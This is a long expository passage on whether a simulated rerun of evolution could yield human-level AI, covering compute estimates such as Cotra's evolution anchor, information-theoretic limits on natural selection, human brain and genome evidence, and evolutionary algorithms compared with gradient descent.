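Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". According to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, he argues that AI advances through new ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In his view, the algorithms that reach human level will therefore look nothing like those of 2020, and we can't learn how much computation they will need by measuring brains or worms. No amount of computing power would have turned ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple written rules, into a modern language model. Alexander compared the method to that of a Victorian scientist who predicts the invention of spaceships by extrapolating the size of ships until they are as big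 as the Moon.

Yudkowsky's objection is a good one against treating 10⁴¹ FLOP as a forecast of how much computation human-level AI will need, but the evolution anchor works better as an upper bound. Sempere, for example, takes it seriously because he thinks that anyone who used as much computation as evolution did would very probably get something as intelligent as people. That could be true even if engineers later found a method that needed a trillionth of the computation. To refute the upper bound, Yudkowsky would have to show that 10⁴¹ FLOP might not be enough, and his argument about new ideas suggests that less would be enough.

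Ahuja and Schmidt also report a reply from Shulman and others, who hold that software progress has depended mostly on hardware. On this view, researchers find good algorithms for a given amount of computing power fairly soon after that power becomes available, so the amount of computation still matters despite new ideas.

Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He finds that no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra was extrapolating, but that Cotra's median date of about 2050 now looks much too late. Cotra's main error was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the date was too late, although the breakthrough he expected hasn't happened.

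None of this tests the evolution anchor, which had only a small weight in the forecast and requires far more computation than anyone has used to train a model. Alexander gives the anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's inputs make it 10⁴¹.

### The distance from today's training runs

The largest training run of known size is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Newer models may well have used more, but developers rarely publish the figure. A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32, and Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much. But at Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, the world's animals performed as much computation as Grok 4's training every 50 seconds.

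Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute for leading language models at about five times a year since 2020. The last column here shows how long that growth would have to continue from Grok 4:

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 | Years at fivefold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hominins only, very simple neurons | 8 × 10³⁴ | 8.2 | 12 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 14.3 | 20 |
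| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest model | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 14.8 | 21 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 17.8 | 25 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed model | 4 × 10⁵¹ | 24.9 | 36 |

The growth can't last 20 years, because most of it comes from spending more money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training multiplies by 3.5 each year, which over 20 years would multiply it by more than 70 billion. A run that cost $100 million at the start would end up costing tens of thousands of times what the world produces in a year.

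Growth may slow much sooner. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, after which lengthening them stops being worthwhile. Leading AI companies have also been adding computing power faster than the world's total supply of AI computing has grown. Once they hold most of that supply, they can grow only as fast as manufacturers make more chips, and Epoch AI notes that investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

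Closing the gap through better chips alone would take much longer. Performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, or an order of magnitude about every six years, which is similar to the rate Shulman and Bostrom assumed in 2012. At that rate, going from the computation used to train Grok 4 to Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP on a fixed budget would take more than 80 years. The largest known AI data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At full capacity, it would take about two trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP.

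A straightforward rerun is therefore infeasible for now, even by the lowest of these estimates for all of animal evolution. Anyone who expects to rerun evolution has to assume that the computation required can be greatly reduced.

### Where evolution was wasteful

Shulman and Bostrom think large savings in computation are plausible, because natural selection favoured intelligence only where its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A cleverer animal may take longer to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten within weeks has little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune systems, which must keep changing because parasites keep evolving.

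Lethal mutations also keep recurring under natural selection, which makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. A population can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could screen out the lethal mutations, change the conditions to move a stuck population along, and score candidates directly on a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

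Using a smaller population could also reduce the computation. The number of worms in nature depends on their food supply, not on how many a search for intelligence needs. If a million candidates at a time were enough, instead of 10²¹, that change alone would cut Cotra's total by 15 orders of magnitude to 10²⁶ FLOP, less than it took to train Grok 4. But a smaller population produces fewer rare mutations in each generation, so the search might need many more generations or never succeed.

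### Bodies and surroundings

The neuron count leaves out some of the computation. A brain responds to what its owner sees, touches and does, so a rerun of evolution has to simulate those things too. Sempere compares this to AlphaGo, whose training required a simulated Go board as well as a neural network. He doesn't know how much computation a sufficient simulated world would take, and thinks Cotra's estimate could be off by many orders of magnitude.

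His least demanding example is the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running this hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and that a supercomputer simulating the Earth's atmosphere would take 4 × 10²⁹. Both figures are negligible compared with 10⁴¹.

But these figures are for a single copy of each simulation, and one game of Minecraft could not hold 10²¹ worms. If each worm needed its own copy, simulating the surroundings would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the nervous systems, and Cotra's total would rise to about 5 × 10⁴⁸. A worm surely needs less than a whole copy, and many worms could share a world, but the simulation would then have to track how each worm changes it. The atmospheric simulation is a poor guide here because it treats large blocks of air as uniform,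 while a nematode lives among grains of soil.

At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose proposes simulating every atom. He assumes 10²⁸ atoms for each of 10¹⁰ people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes each atom takes one FLOP per second to simulate. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that one FLOP/s per atom is probably far too little, since atoms affect each other, and that the factor of a million is arbitrary.

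Shulman and Bostrom doubt that evolving intelligence requires such realism. AI programs often develop in very abstract worlds, such as tournaments of simple games, and an artificial world designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Testing an animal's competence well might also take far less computation than simulating its brain for its whole life. This seems to answer anyone who insists on simulating every atom, but it doesn't show that a simple world would be enough, because animals that evolve in one may become very good at surviving there without becoming generally intelligent.

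Ahuja and Schmidt describe two more requirements, which come from the physicist Jennifer Lin. The simulated animals need bodies with senses and limbs, because otherwise their surroundings can't select among their brains. The program must also be able to produce as wide a range of brain designs as evolution did, and nobody knows how to specify that range. Lin thinks simulating the environment might take up a large part of the total computation, but she doesn't expect it to be the main obstacle for engineers.

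### An estimate from sunlight

Ege Erdil, another AI forecasting researcher, starts from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, rather than counting animals or atoms. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, so the energy supply limits how much computation can occur. Erdil then greatly reduces his estimate because living things use far more energy than this minimum and most sunlight plays no part in evolution. His final figure is 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

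Ahuja and Schmidt think this is still too high. They replace the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of a real human brain and get 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Using the efficiency of a whole human body, they get 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. These estimates also depend on assumptions about where the energy went. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, all the energy the Earth receives in a billion years would power 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Getting down to about 10⁴⁰ requires assuming that only a few ten-millionths of that energy went into computing, and that share is almost as hard to estimate as the number of worms.

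Energy also limits only the computation that living things carried out, not the computation needed to imitate them. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. For example, a computer needs a great many operations to predict where a falling leaf will land.

### Why nobody knows the size of the saving

Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Applied to their own corrected totals, this leaves almost every possibility open:

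| Saving | From the cheapest total, 3 × 10⁴¹ | From the most expensive, 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³⁶ | 4 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

An ordinary laptop could do 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in less than a day, and 4 × 10²⁶ is slightly less than Grok 4's training took. At the other end, 4 × 10⁴⁶ is about 20 orders of magnitude more than that training took. The table leaves out the computation needed to simulate the surroundings, or to repeat attempts if evolution needed luck. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that luck could raise the total by as much as six orders of magnitude. It might add nothing if the important abilities all evolved within the last 10 million years, since a hard step is unlikely to fall within so short a period.

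We could narrow the range if someone had evolved general intelligence on a computer, or come close. Evolutionary algorithms have solved many smaller problems, but their efficiency on those may not carry over to evolving something like a human mind.

It is also unclear what an engineer should select for. Simulated apes can be scored on puzzles, but the search begins with something like a worm, and nobody knows which differences between worms matter for intelligence hundreds of millions of years later. A test that selects for the wrong differences would save computation in every generation but fail to produce intelligence.

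The ways of reducing computation may also interfere with each other. A simulation meant only to produce intelligence would need much less computation without parasites, predators and rivals. But outwitting rivals may be part of why the benefits of intelligence outweighed its drawbacks for our ancestors, and without rivals a larger brain might be only a burden.

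## How much information natural selection added in the human lineage

A search can use an enormous amount of computation and still produce a short answer, as when someone tries a million combinations to find the six digits that open a lock. The result of evolution's search is stored in the genome. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) put the complete DNA sequence of a human being at about 700 megabytes. Most of the useful information in it is far older than the genus *Homo*. If selection added only a little in the last 2.4 million years, someone who could already build an ape's mind might need to add only a little to build a human one.

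Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. DNA has four letters, so each position in the sequence holds at most two bits.

### One bit per generation

Suppose every pair of parents has four children and two survive to reproduce, which keeps the population steady. Selection can at most save everyone who carries a genetic variant, which doubles the variant's share of the population. A variant that starts in one individual out of 1,024 therefore needs at least ten generations to spread to everyone. Picking one item out of 1,024 takes ten bits, so selection has supplied at most one bit per generation.

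Kimura made the first calculation of this kind in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information by how unlikely a genotype would be to arise by chance, and showed that information accumulates in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. With the loss he assumed, the rate is about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had gained about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

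The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already found that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant to the whole population doesn't depend on how strong selection is. Stronger selection spreads the variant faster but causes more deaths in each generation. Kimura noticed that this number of deaths exactly measures the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains.

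*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit that Worden first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. That is one bit for four offspring and 1.6 for six. Worden counts information in observable traits instead of DNA letters. For example, a population with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if selection makes everyone blue-eyed. He says a species can briefly exceed the limit. If one gene had switched off eye development in moles, their descendants could recover a whole eye in a few generations by switching it back on.

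All the traits under selection share this allowance, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation. The whole population shares it too. Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a popular version of the argument, puts the limit for mammals at roughly one bit per generation for the entire gene pool.

*Homo* has existed for 2.4 million years, or 96,000 generations of 25 years. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 96,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes, about the size of a text file containing 2,000 words of English. Worden concludes that the human brain must contain very little new design information compared with what mammalian brains already had.

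### How sex loosens the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result. In his model a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half reproduces. The population gains up to roughly one bit per generation if offspring differ from their parents only by mutation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits if parents mix their genomes.

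If every position in a genome of 10⁸ positions, the figure Worden uses for humans, is set at random, an individual has the good variant at 50 million positions on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The fitter half have about 4,000 more good variants than the average, and most of that gain passes to their children. Sex also mixes the parents' variants into new combinations, some of them better than either parent's, so selection can produce a similar gain in the next generation. After about 25,000 generations, or 625,000 years, nearly every position would have the good variant. Without sex, good variants that arise in different individuals can't be combined, so the descendants of those individuals compete and most of the variants die out.

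Worden objects that MacKay never properly defines information, and that fitness is more like a product than a sum. A protein's shape depends on how its parts interact, and if a chain of chemical reactions needs several enzymes, one useless enzyme can stop the whole chain. Good new variants are also rare and take time to appear.

Worden overstates the point about products. If many genes each multiply fitness by a factor slightly above or below one, the logarithm of fitness is a sum. Selection that keeps the fitter half depends only on how individuals rank, and taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking, so MacKay's result would still hold. Worden's objection does hold for variants that do nothing unless several others are present.

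Peck and Waxman show how much these interactions matter, using a standard model of evolution with an adjustable setting for how strongly positions in a genome affect one another. Without interactions, a population starting from a random genome eventually reaches the best one, which means changing about three-quarters of the positions. If every position affects every other, the population gets stuck at a genome that no single change can improve. For a genome of five million positions, this happens after about 17 beneficial mutations. Evolution clearly didn't stop after 17 improvements, so real genomes must lie somewhere between these extremes.

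Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound. They define information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what they would have been without it. If evolution could start again under the same conditions, a position under strong selection would probably end up with the same letter, while a position free of selection might end up with any of the four. The gain in each generation obeys

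ΔD ≤ k · N · C

D is the information in bits and N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 where selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. It is 0 if they all have the same number of offspring, and 1 if half the population has none and the other half has twice the average. In *information geometry 16*, the mathematician John Baez gives a related theorem that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness.

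This bound exceeds the older ones by a factor of about N because Kimura and Worden left out chance. In a finite population, a new variant sometimes spreads to everyone by luck alone. Weak selection only needs to shift the odds, which takes very few extra deaths, and it can do so at a great many positions at once. Strong selection is much less efficient, and in the extreme case it gains only the one bit per unit of C that the older limits allowed.

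Hledík and colleagues take an effective population of 10,000 for humans and set C at 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. Here is what the various limits come to over 96,000 generations:

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total over 2.4 million years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | 3.5 kilobytes |
| One bit per generation | 1 | 12 kilobytes |
| Worden, six offspring per pair | 1.6 | 19 kilobytes |
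| Hledík and colleagues' human example | 600 | 7.2 megabytes |
| MacKay, 10⁸ positions | up to about 10,000 | all 12.5 megabytes, in about a quarter of the time |

So 12 kilobytes isn't a safe upper limit. The bound from Hledík and colleagues allows about 600 times as much information as the popular one, and Worden's conclusion about the brain doesn't follow from it. They think selection is unlikely to have come near their bound, because some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and because changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

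### What changed in the genome

The first full comparison of the human and chimpanzee genomes, in 2005, found about 35 million single-letter differences and five million places where one genome has gained or lost a stretch of DNA. More complete ape genomes, published in 2025, revealed further differences in long, repetitive regions that earlier methods could not read. If half of the single-letter changes happened in the human lineage, at a steady rate over 8 million years, about five million of them have arisen since *Homo* appeared.

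Most of these changes probably had no effect on survival. Peck and Waxman note that selection removes harmful changes from at least 7% of the human genome, and a change in the large remainder may make no difference. They warn against counting two bits for every letter in this 7%, which would give 49 megabytes of useful information. In their model with strong interactions, selection protects every position in the final genome, yet only about one position in 300,000 has changed from its random starting letter.

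The one-bit limit allows a rough estimate of how many new mutations selection could have spread. A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of most genes, so taking a mutation from a single copy to all of them takes about 14 bits. Selection could therefore have spread about 6,700 mutations with 96,000 bits, or one in 800 of the five million. The rest would have spread by chance. Under the looser bound the number could be much higher, and nobody has a reliable count of the mutations that mattered.

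Proteins changed very little. Nearly a third are identical in humans and chimpanzees, and a typical one differs in only two amino acids. Many biologists have therefore looked for the important changes in the DNA that controls when and where genes are active.

Katherine Pollard and colleagues found candidates in 2006 by searching for sequences that had stayed almost the same in other animals but changed quickly in humans. The most extreme of these human accelerated regions, HAR1, is 118 letters long. Chickens and chimpanzees differ at two of those letters, while humans and chimpanzees differ at 18. HAR1 is active in the developing cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Researchers have since catalogued about 3,000 such regions, most of them outside genes.

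In a 2015 experiment, mouse embryos with the human version of one of these regions developed a cortex about 12% larger than embryos with the chimpanzee version. But not every difference in these regions adds something new. In 2023 Sean Whalen, Pollard and colleagues predicted the effects of the human changes in 2,645 regions, and found that in 43% of them some changes strongly counteracted others. A second mutation may often have repaired the side effects of the first, so the number of changes can overstate how much a region's function changed.

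The *NOTCH2NL* genes show how much a single event can do. They are partial copies of *NOTCH2*, a much older gene that helps control how cells develop. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken versions. In our ancestors, about three to four million years ago, part of *NOTCH2* seems to have overwritten the damaged part of a copy and made it work. Two teams reported in 2018 that the repaired genes delay stem cells in the developing cortex from turning into neurons, so the stem cells divide for longer and eventually produce more neurons.

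In one step, that repair replaced a stretch of DNA with a sequence that selection had refined over hundreds of millions of years, so the number of letters changed is a poor measure of how much new design it required. *NOTCH2NL* and the region tested in mice both affect the size of the cortex. No one has shown that any known change accounts for language or abstract reasoning.

### A scaled-up primate brain

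If human brains differ from those of other primates mainly in size, a few changes of this kind might explain much of the difference. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has made the best-known case that size is the main difference. She dissolves a brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stains the nuclei that come from neurons and counts a sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about 16 billion of them in the cortex.

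She compared this number with what the pattern in other primates predicts. In primates, the number of neurons grows almost in proportion to the brain's mass, so a brain as heavy as ours should have about 93 billion neurons, close to the number she found. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains get larger, so a brain ten times as heavy has far fewer than ten times as many neurons. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of roughly 35 kilograms.

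Chimpanzees have an estimated 28 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. Each round of cell division doubles the number of stem cells, so fewer than two extra rounds would make up the difference if every brain region grew in the same proportion. The genetic instructions to keep dividing for a little longer could be short.

Some researchers dispute that size is the main difference. The human figure came from the brains of only four men, and a count of neurons leaves out how they connect. The argument has centred on the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning. Herculano-Houzel's group reported in 2016 that it holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. In 2018, Chad Donahue and colleagues used brain scans to measure its volume and found that its share of the cortex's grey matter is about 1.2 times as large in humans as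 in chimpanzees. Both results could be right, because the two groups drew the region's boundaries differently and one counted neurons while the other measured volume.

I think the neuron counts make it hard to argue that the human brain is built on an entirely new plan. But they don't show whether a chimpanzee's brain, made three times larger and otherwise unchanged, would think like a person's. The extra neurons may have been useful only because selection also adjusted their connections, or lengthened childhood to allow time to train them.

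### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is too small to hold a list of the brain's connections, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated in 2019. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could hold such a list, because the worm's 302 neurons have only about 7,000 connections, which would take about 63,000 bits.

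Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. He infers that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain, such as "cells of this type connect to nearby cells of that type", which a developing animal applies repeatedly. He argues that these rules account for much of what animals can do. A spider can hunt soon after it hatches and a foal can stand within hours of birth, which leaves them little time to learn. On his account, the rules also provide the inductive bias that networks with random starting weights lack.

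The arithmetic doesn't show how much of a human brain's wiring is innate. Simple rules could determine nearly all the connections, or they could set up a rough structure that experience fills in. The second seems more likely for people, who learn more, and for longer, than spiders do.

In 2024, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether such rules could work in artificial networks. They gave every neuron in a large network a short binary label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of any two neurons and computed the strength of their connection. The small network represented the genome, and the large one represented the brain.

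A layer that connects 784 inputs to 800 neurons has 627,200 weights. If each label is 10 bits long, a small network with 20 inputs, 30 intermediate units and one output can generate them all from 661 numbers, nearly 1,000 times fewer. Those 661 numbers can't reproduce every possible set of weights, so the method works only if the useful sets follow a pattern.

Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by factors of hundreds or more. Some of the regenerated networks performed almost as well before any training as the fully trained originals. Compression had discarded details that mattered only for the original task, and on harder problems the compressed networks also learned new tasks faster than networks that started from random weights.

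But the researchers had to train the large network first and then fit the small one to its learned weights, whereas animals don't inherit learned connections. The experiment shows that a capable network can have a short description, and that engineers can extract one from a network they already have. It gives much less reason to think they could have found the description without the trained network.

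### A short description may be hard to find

The size of an answer is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. Twelve kilobytes can encode 2^96,000 possibilities, so nobody could find the information that natural selection added in the hominin lineage by trying every one.

Evolution avoided that search because many of its steps were useful in themselves. An engineer would need a similar path, with a test at each stage that rewards partial progress. In the best case, 96,000 yes-or-no answers could settle 96,000 bits, but evolution needed the lives and deaths of a whole generation to produce each answer. Even a small amount of information added in the hominin lineage may therefore take a great deal of computation to rediscover.

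The additions depend on much older cells as well as much older abilities. *NOTCH2NL* has an effect because cells already use a signalling system that is far older than primates. The genome depends on an egg cell that can read it and a mother's body that supports the embryo. Later, it also depends on the senses through which the brain gets its experience. Similarly, a short computer program can do a great deal by calling a large library of existing code, but it is useless on a machine without that library.

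Anyone who hopes to add 12 kilobytes to a machine therefore needs a machine that can use them. Engineers might be able to translate the genetic changes instead of copying them. If the most important change amounted to "make more cortex", they could enlarge a network by changing a few numbers in its design. But a change to how a particular type of neuron finds its partners might have no counterpart in their system.

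### Inheritance outside the genome

People also inherit a great deal that is not in their genes. In cumulative culture, each generation learns skills and knowledge from earlier ones and improves on them, producing techniques that no one could have invented alone. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people prepared as flour. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that the explorers left out steps that make nardoo safe, and so grew weaker even while they had plenty to eat. They had the same kind of brain as the local people but had not learned the recipe that those people had inherited.

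The limits on natural selection don't apply to culture. Someone can learn from many people besides her parents, replace a bad technique within her lifetime and pass on the better one. Peck and Waxman's figures imply that an average book holds about 600 kilobytes of text, 50 times the 12 kilobytes that selection could have added to the whole human gene pool at one bit per generation. A person can read that book in a week, although a bit of text isn't equivalent to a bit of selected DNA, since much of a book is redundant or useless for survival.

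Natural selection may have contributed to human cognition mainly by making people good at learning from each other. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but solved roughly twice as many problems that involved copying a solution or following another's attention. The testers were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

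Genes and culture also influenced each other. Cooking, for example, probably made food easier to digest, which would have helped our ancestors meet the energy needs of a large brain, and a larger brain could learn more recipes. This makes it hard to say how much of a modern adult's ability comes from genes and how much from culture.

Genes clearly don't contain algebra or writing, since people with brains about as large as ours lived for more than 200,000 years without either. A rerun of evolution that exactly reproduced the human genome would produce newborns with no one to teach them. Their descendants might need thousands more generations to work out what a schoolchild now learns from other people.

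## Evolutionary algorithms compared with gradient descent, and what they have produced

Anyone who wants to rerun evolution also has to choose a search method. The estimates of 10⁴¹ FLOP and above assume a search like nature's, which tries random changes on whole animals, but engineers train almost all leading AI systems by gradient descent. The compute needed for a rerun depends partly on how much less information each trial provides under mutation and selection than under gradient descent.

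### One generation

An evolutionary algorithm can work on anything that a computer can vary and score. Suppose engineers want an antenna made of bent wire, and describe each design by a list of lengths and angles. One generation might go like this:

1. Simulate 100 designs and score how well each one sends and receives. The rule that produces the score is the fitness function.
2. Keep the 20 best designs and discard the rest.
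3. Make 80 new designs by copying the survivors, sometimes combining numbers from two parents.
4. Change a few numbers in each new design at random.

The 100 designs then go back to the first step. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites carrying an antenna, shaped like a twisted paper clip, that engineers had evolved in much this way.

### The evolution-strategies update

Evolution strategies (ES) are a family of evolutionary algorithms from the 1960s. Modern versions start from a single parent network, score many randomly altered copies of it, and combine all the alterations into one step. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, use this update:

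θ_new = θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the parent's list of parameters and n is the number of copies. Copy i differs from the parent by σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the alterations. Fᵢ is the copy's score and α is the step size. The sum runs over all the copies, so the parent moves towards the alterations in high-scoring copies and away from those in low-scoring ones.

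In the earlier example, a model predicts 2θ where the right answer is 6. At θ = 2 the squared error was 4 and its slope was −8. Suppose the score is minus the error, σ is 0.1, and two copies have opposite alterations, ε = 1 and ε = −1. Their parameters are 2.1 and 1.9, and they score −3.24 and −4.84. Multiplying each score by its ε and adding the results gives −3.24 + 4.84 = 1.6. Dividing that by 2 × 0.1 gives 8, which is the slope of the score. With a step size of 0.025 the parameter moves to 2.2, the same value gradient descent reached, without calculating a derivative.

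Apart from scaling, the sum estimates the covariance between score and alteration, which is also what changes a population's average in the Price equation. But ES then builds the average network and makes it the only parent of the next generation, whereas a natural population has to continue from the surviving individuals, along with any harmful mutations they carry.

### One score or a billion slopes

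Two trials were enough to find the slope with one parameter, but with many parameters ES gets much less from each trial than gradient descent does. Scoring a copy produces one number for the whole network, whereas gradient descent calculates a slope for every parameter by working backwards through the network. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving out this backward calculation saves about two-thirds of the computation. By that estimate, gradient descent can calculate all billion slopes for a billion-parameter network with about as much computation as ES needs to score three copies.

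The shortage of information makes the ES step very noisy. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out how noisy when the score rises along a straight slope. In a network with d parameters, the useful part of the step has an average size of α, and the part at right angles to the slope has a typical size of

α · √((d − 1)/n)

With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the useless part is about 15,000 times as large as the useful one.

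This matters little if most directions don't affect the score, because steps in those directions do no harm. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a model that receives every input twice. It has twice as many parameters, but ES solves the problem just as quickly if σ and the step size are halved. The difficulty depends on the number of directions that affect the score, which may be far smaller than the number of parameters.

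It also matters less when no exact gradient is available. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and there is often no formula connecting a network's parameters to a reward such as winning a game. The usual methods vary the system's actions at random and estimate a gradient from the results. The noise in that estimate grows with the number of actions, since any of them might have caused the win. ES alters the network once and then uses it for the whole game, so its noise doesn't grow with the length of the game.

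### Small mutations

Mutation and selection follow the same path as gradient descent, on average, if the mutations are small enough. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple process with one network and no population. In each step, a program adds a small random number to every parameter and keeps the altered network only if its error hasn't risen. As the mutations shrink, the average path of the parameters approaches

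dθ/dt = −(σ/√(2π)) · ∇L/|∇L|

Here t counts the steps, σ is the typical size of the change to each parameter, ∇L is the gradient of the error and |∇L| is its length. This is gradient descent with steps of a fixed length, about 0.4σ. The network moves downhill on average because the program keeps mutations that point slightly downhill and rejects their opposites, while sideways movements are equally likely in either direction and cancel out. If the program sometimes accepts a worse network, with a probability that falls as the increase in error grows, the average path becomes that of ordinary gradient descent.

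Whitelam and colleagues tested the result by training two networks, one with 90 parameters and one with 7,489, to reproduce a sine wave. They averaged the weights over 1,000 evolved runs of the small network and 100 runs of the large one. The averages were close to the weights that gradient descent produced.

But the evolutionary method needed much more work than gradient descent. In the small network, ten mutations covered the same distance as one step of gradient descent, so 1,000 runs needed 10,000 trials to reproduce each step. A single run also learns, but it wanders. Whitelam and colleagues' formulas imply that one step typically moves the larger network about 150 times as far sideways as downhill. The downhill movement adds up while the sideways movement partly cancels, so on a steady slope the total downhill movement would match the net sideways movement after about 24,000 steps.

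The proof doesn't cover large mutations, networks that change their structure, or populations whose members exchange information. Natural selection involves all of these. The repair of *NOTCH2NL*, for example, replaced a whole stretch of DNA in one event. So we can't conclude that natural selection was just a slow form of gradient descent.

### What selection can learn

In 2009 Leslie Valiant published a more general account of what mutation and selection can achieve in a reasonable time. In his model, each organism responds to a situation x with r(x), which is either +1 or −1, and the ideal response is f(x). The organism's performance is the average of r(x)·f(x) over the situations it meets. An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

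In each generation, the organism produces mutants, and selection picks one that is measurably better or, if there is none, one that is no worse. A family of ideal responses is evolvable if this process gets close to a score of 1 for every member, with the number of generations and mutants growing only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable families are exactly those learnable through "correlational statistical queries". A learner of this kind chooses a test function φ and receives only an approximate average of φ(x)·f(x), never an individual example. One direction of the proof was already clear from Valiant's work, according to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020). Feldman supplied the other by showing how to turn any such learner into an evolutionary process, a result that *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs*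 (2020) also uses.

Such a process cannot learn some simple rules. Suppose an animal receives 100 yes-or-no signals, and the right response depends on whether an odd or even number of signals in some hidden group are "yes". If all combinations of signals are equally common, an organism that uses the wrong group does no better than guessing, even if it has 99% of the group right. Selection therefore cannot favor partial progress, and a mutant has to happen upon the exact group out of about 10³⁰ possibilities. A learner that could see individual examples would need only slightly more than 100, because it could find the group by solving simultaneous equations.

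Gradient descent usually fails on this problem too, because its gradients are also averages over examples. So the problem distinguishes both methods from other kinds of algorithm, but not from each other.

Later results were more favorable to evolution. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal responses that gradually change. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), Feldman measured performance by squared error instead and found a large class of evolutionary processes that improve steadily, so evolvability may be more versatile than researchers had thought. Like the Ingenia Theorem, these results concern whole families of functions, not the single case of human cognition.

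### Stepping stones in Avida

If selection depends on feedback at every stage, it should produce a complex ability only when simpler ones are also useful. Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues tested this in 2003 with Avida, a simulated world whose organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that performed certain logical operations on numbers received extra computing time, which let them reproduce faster.

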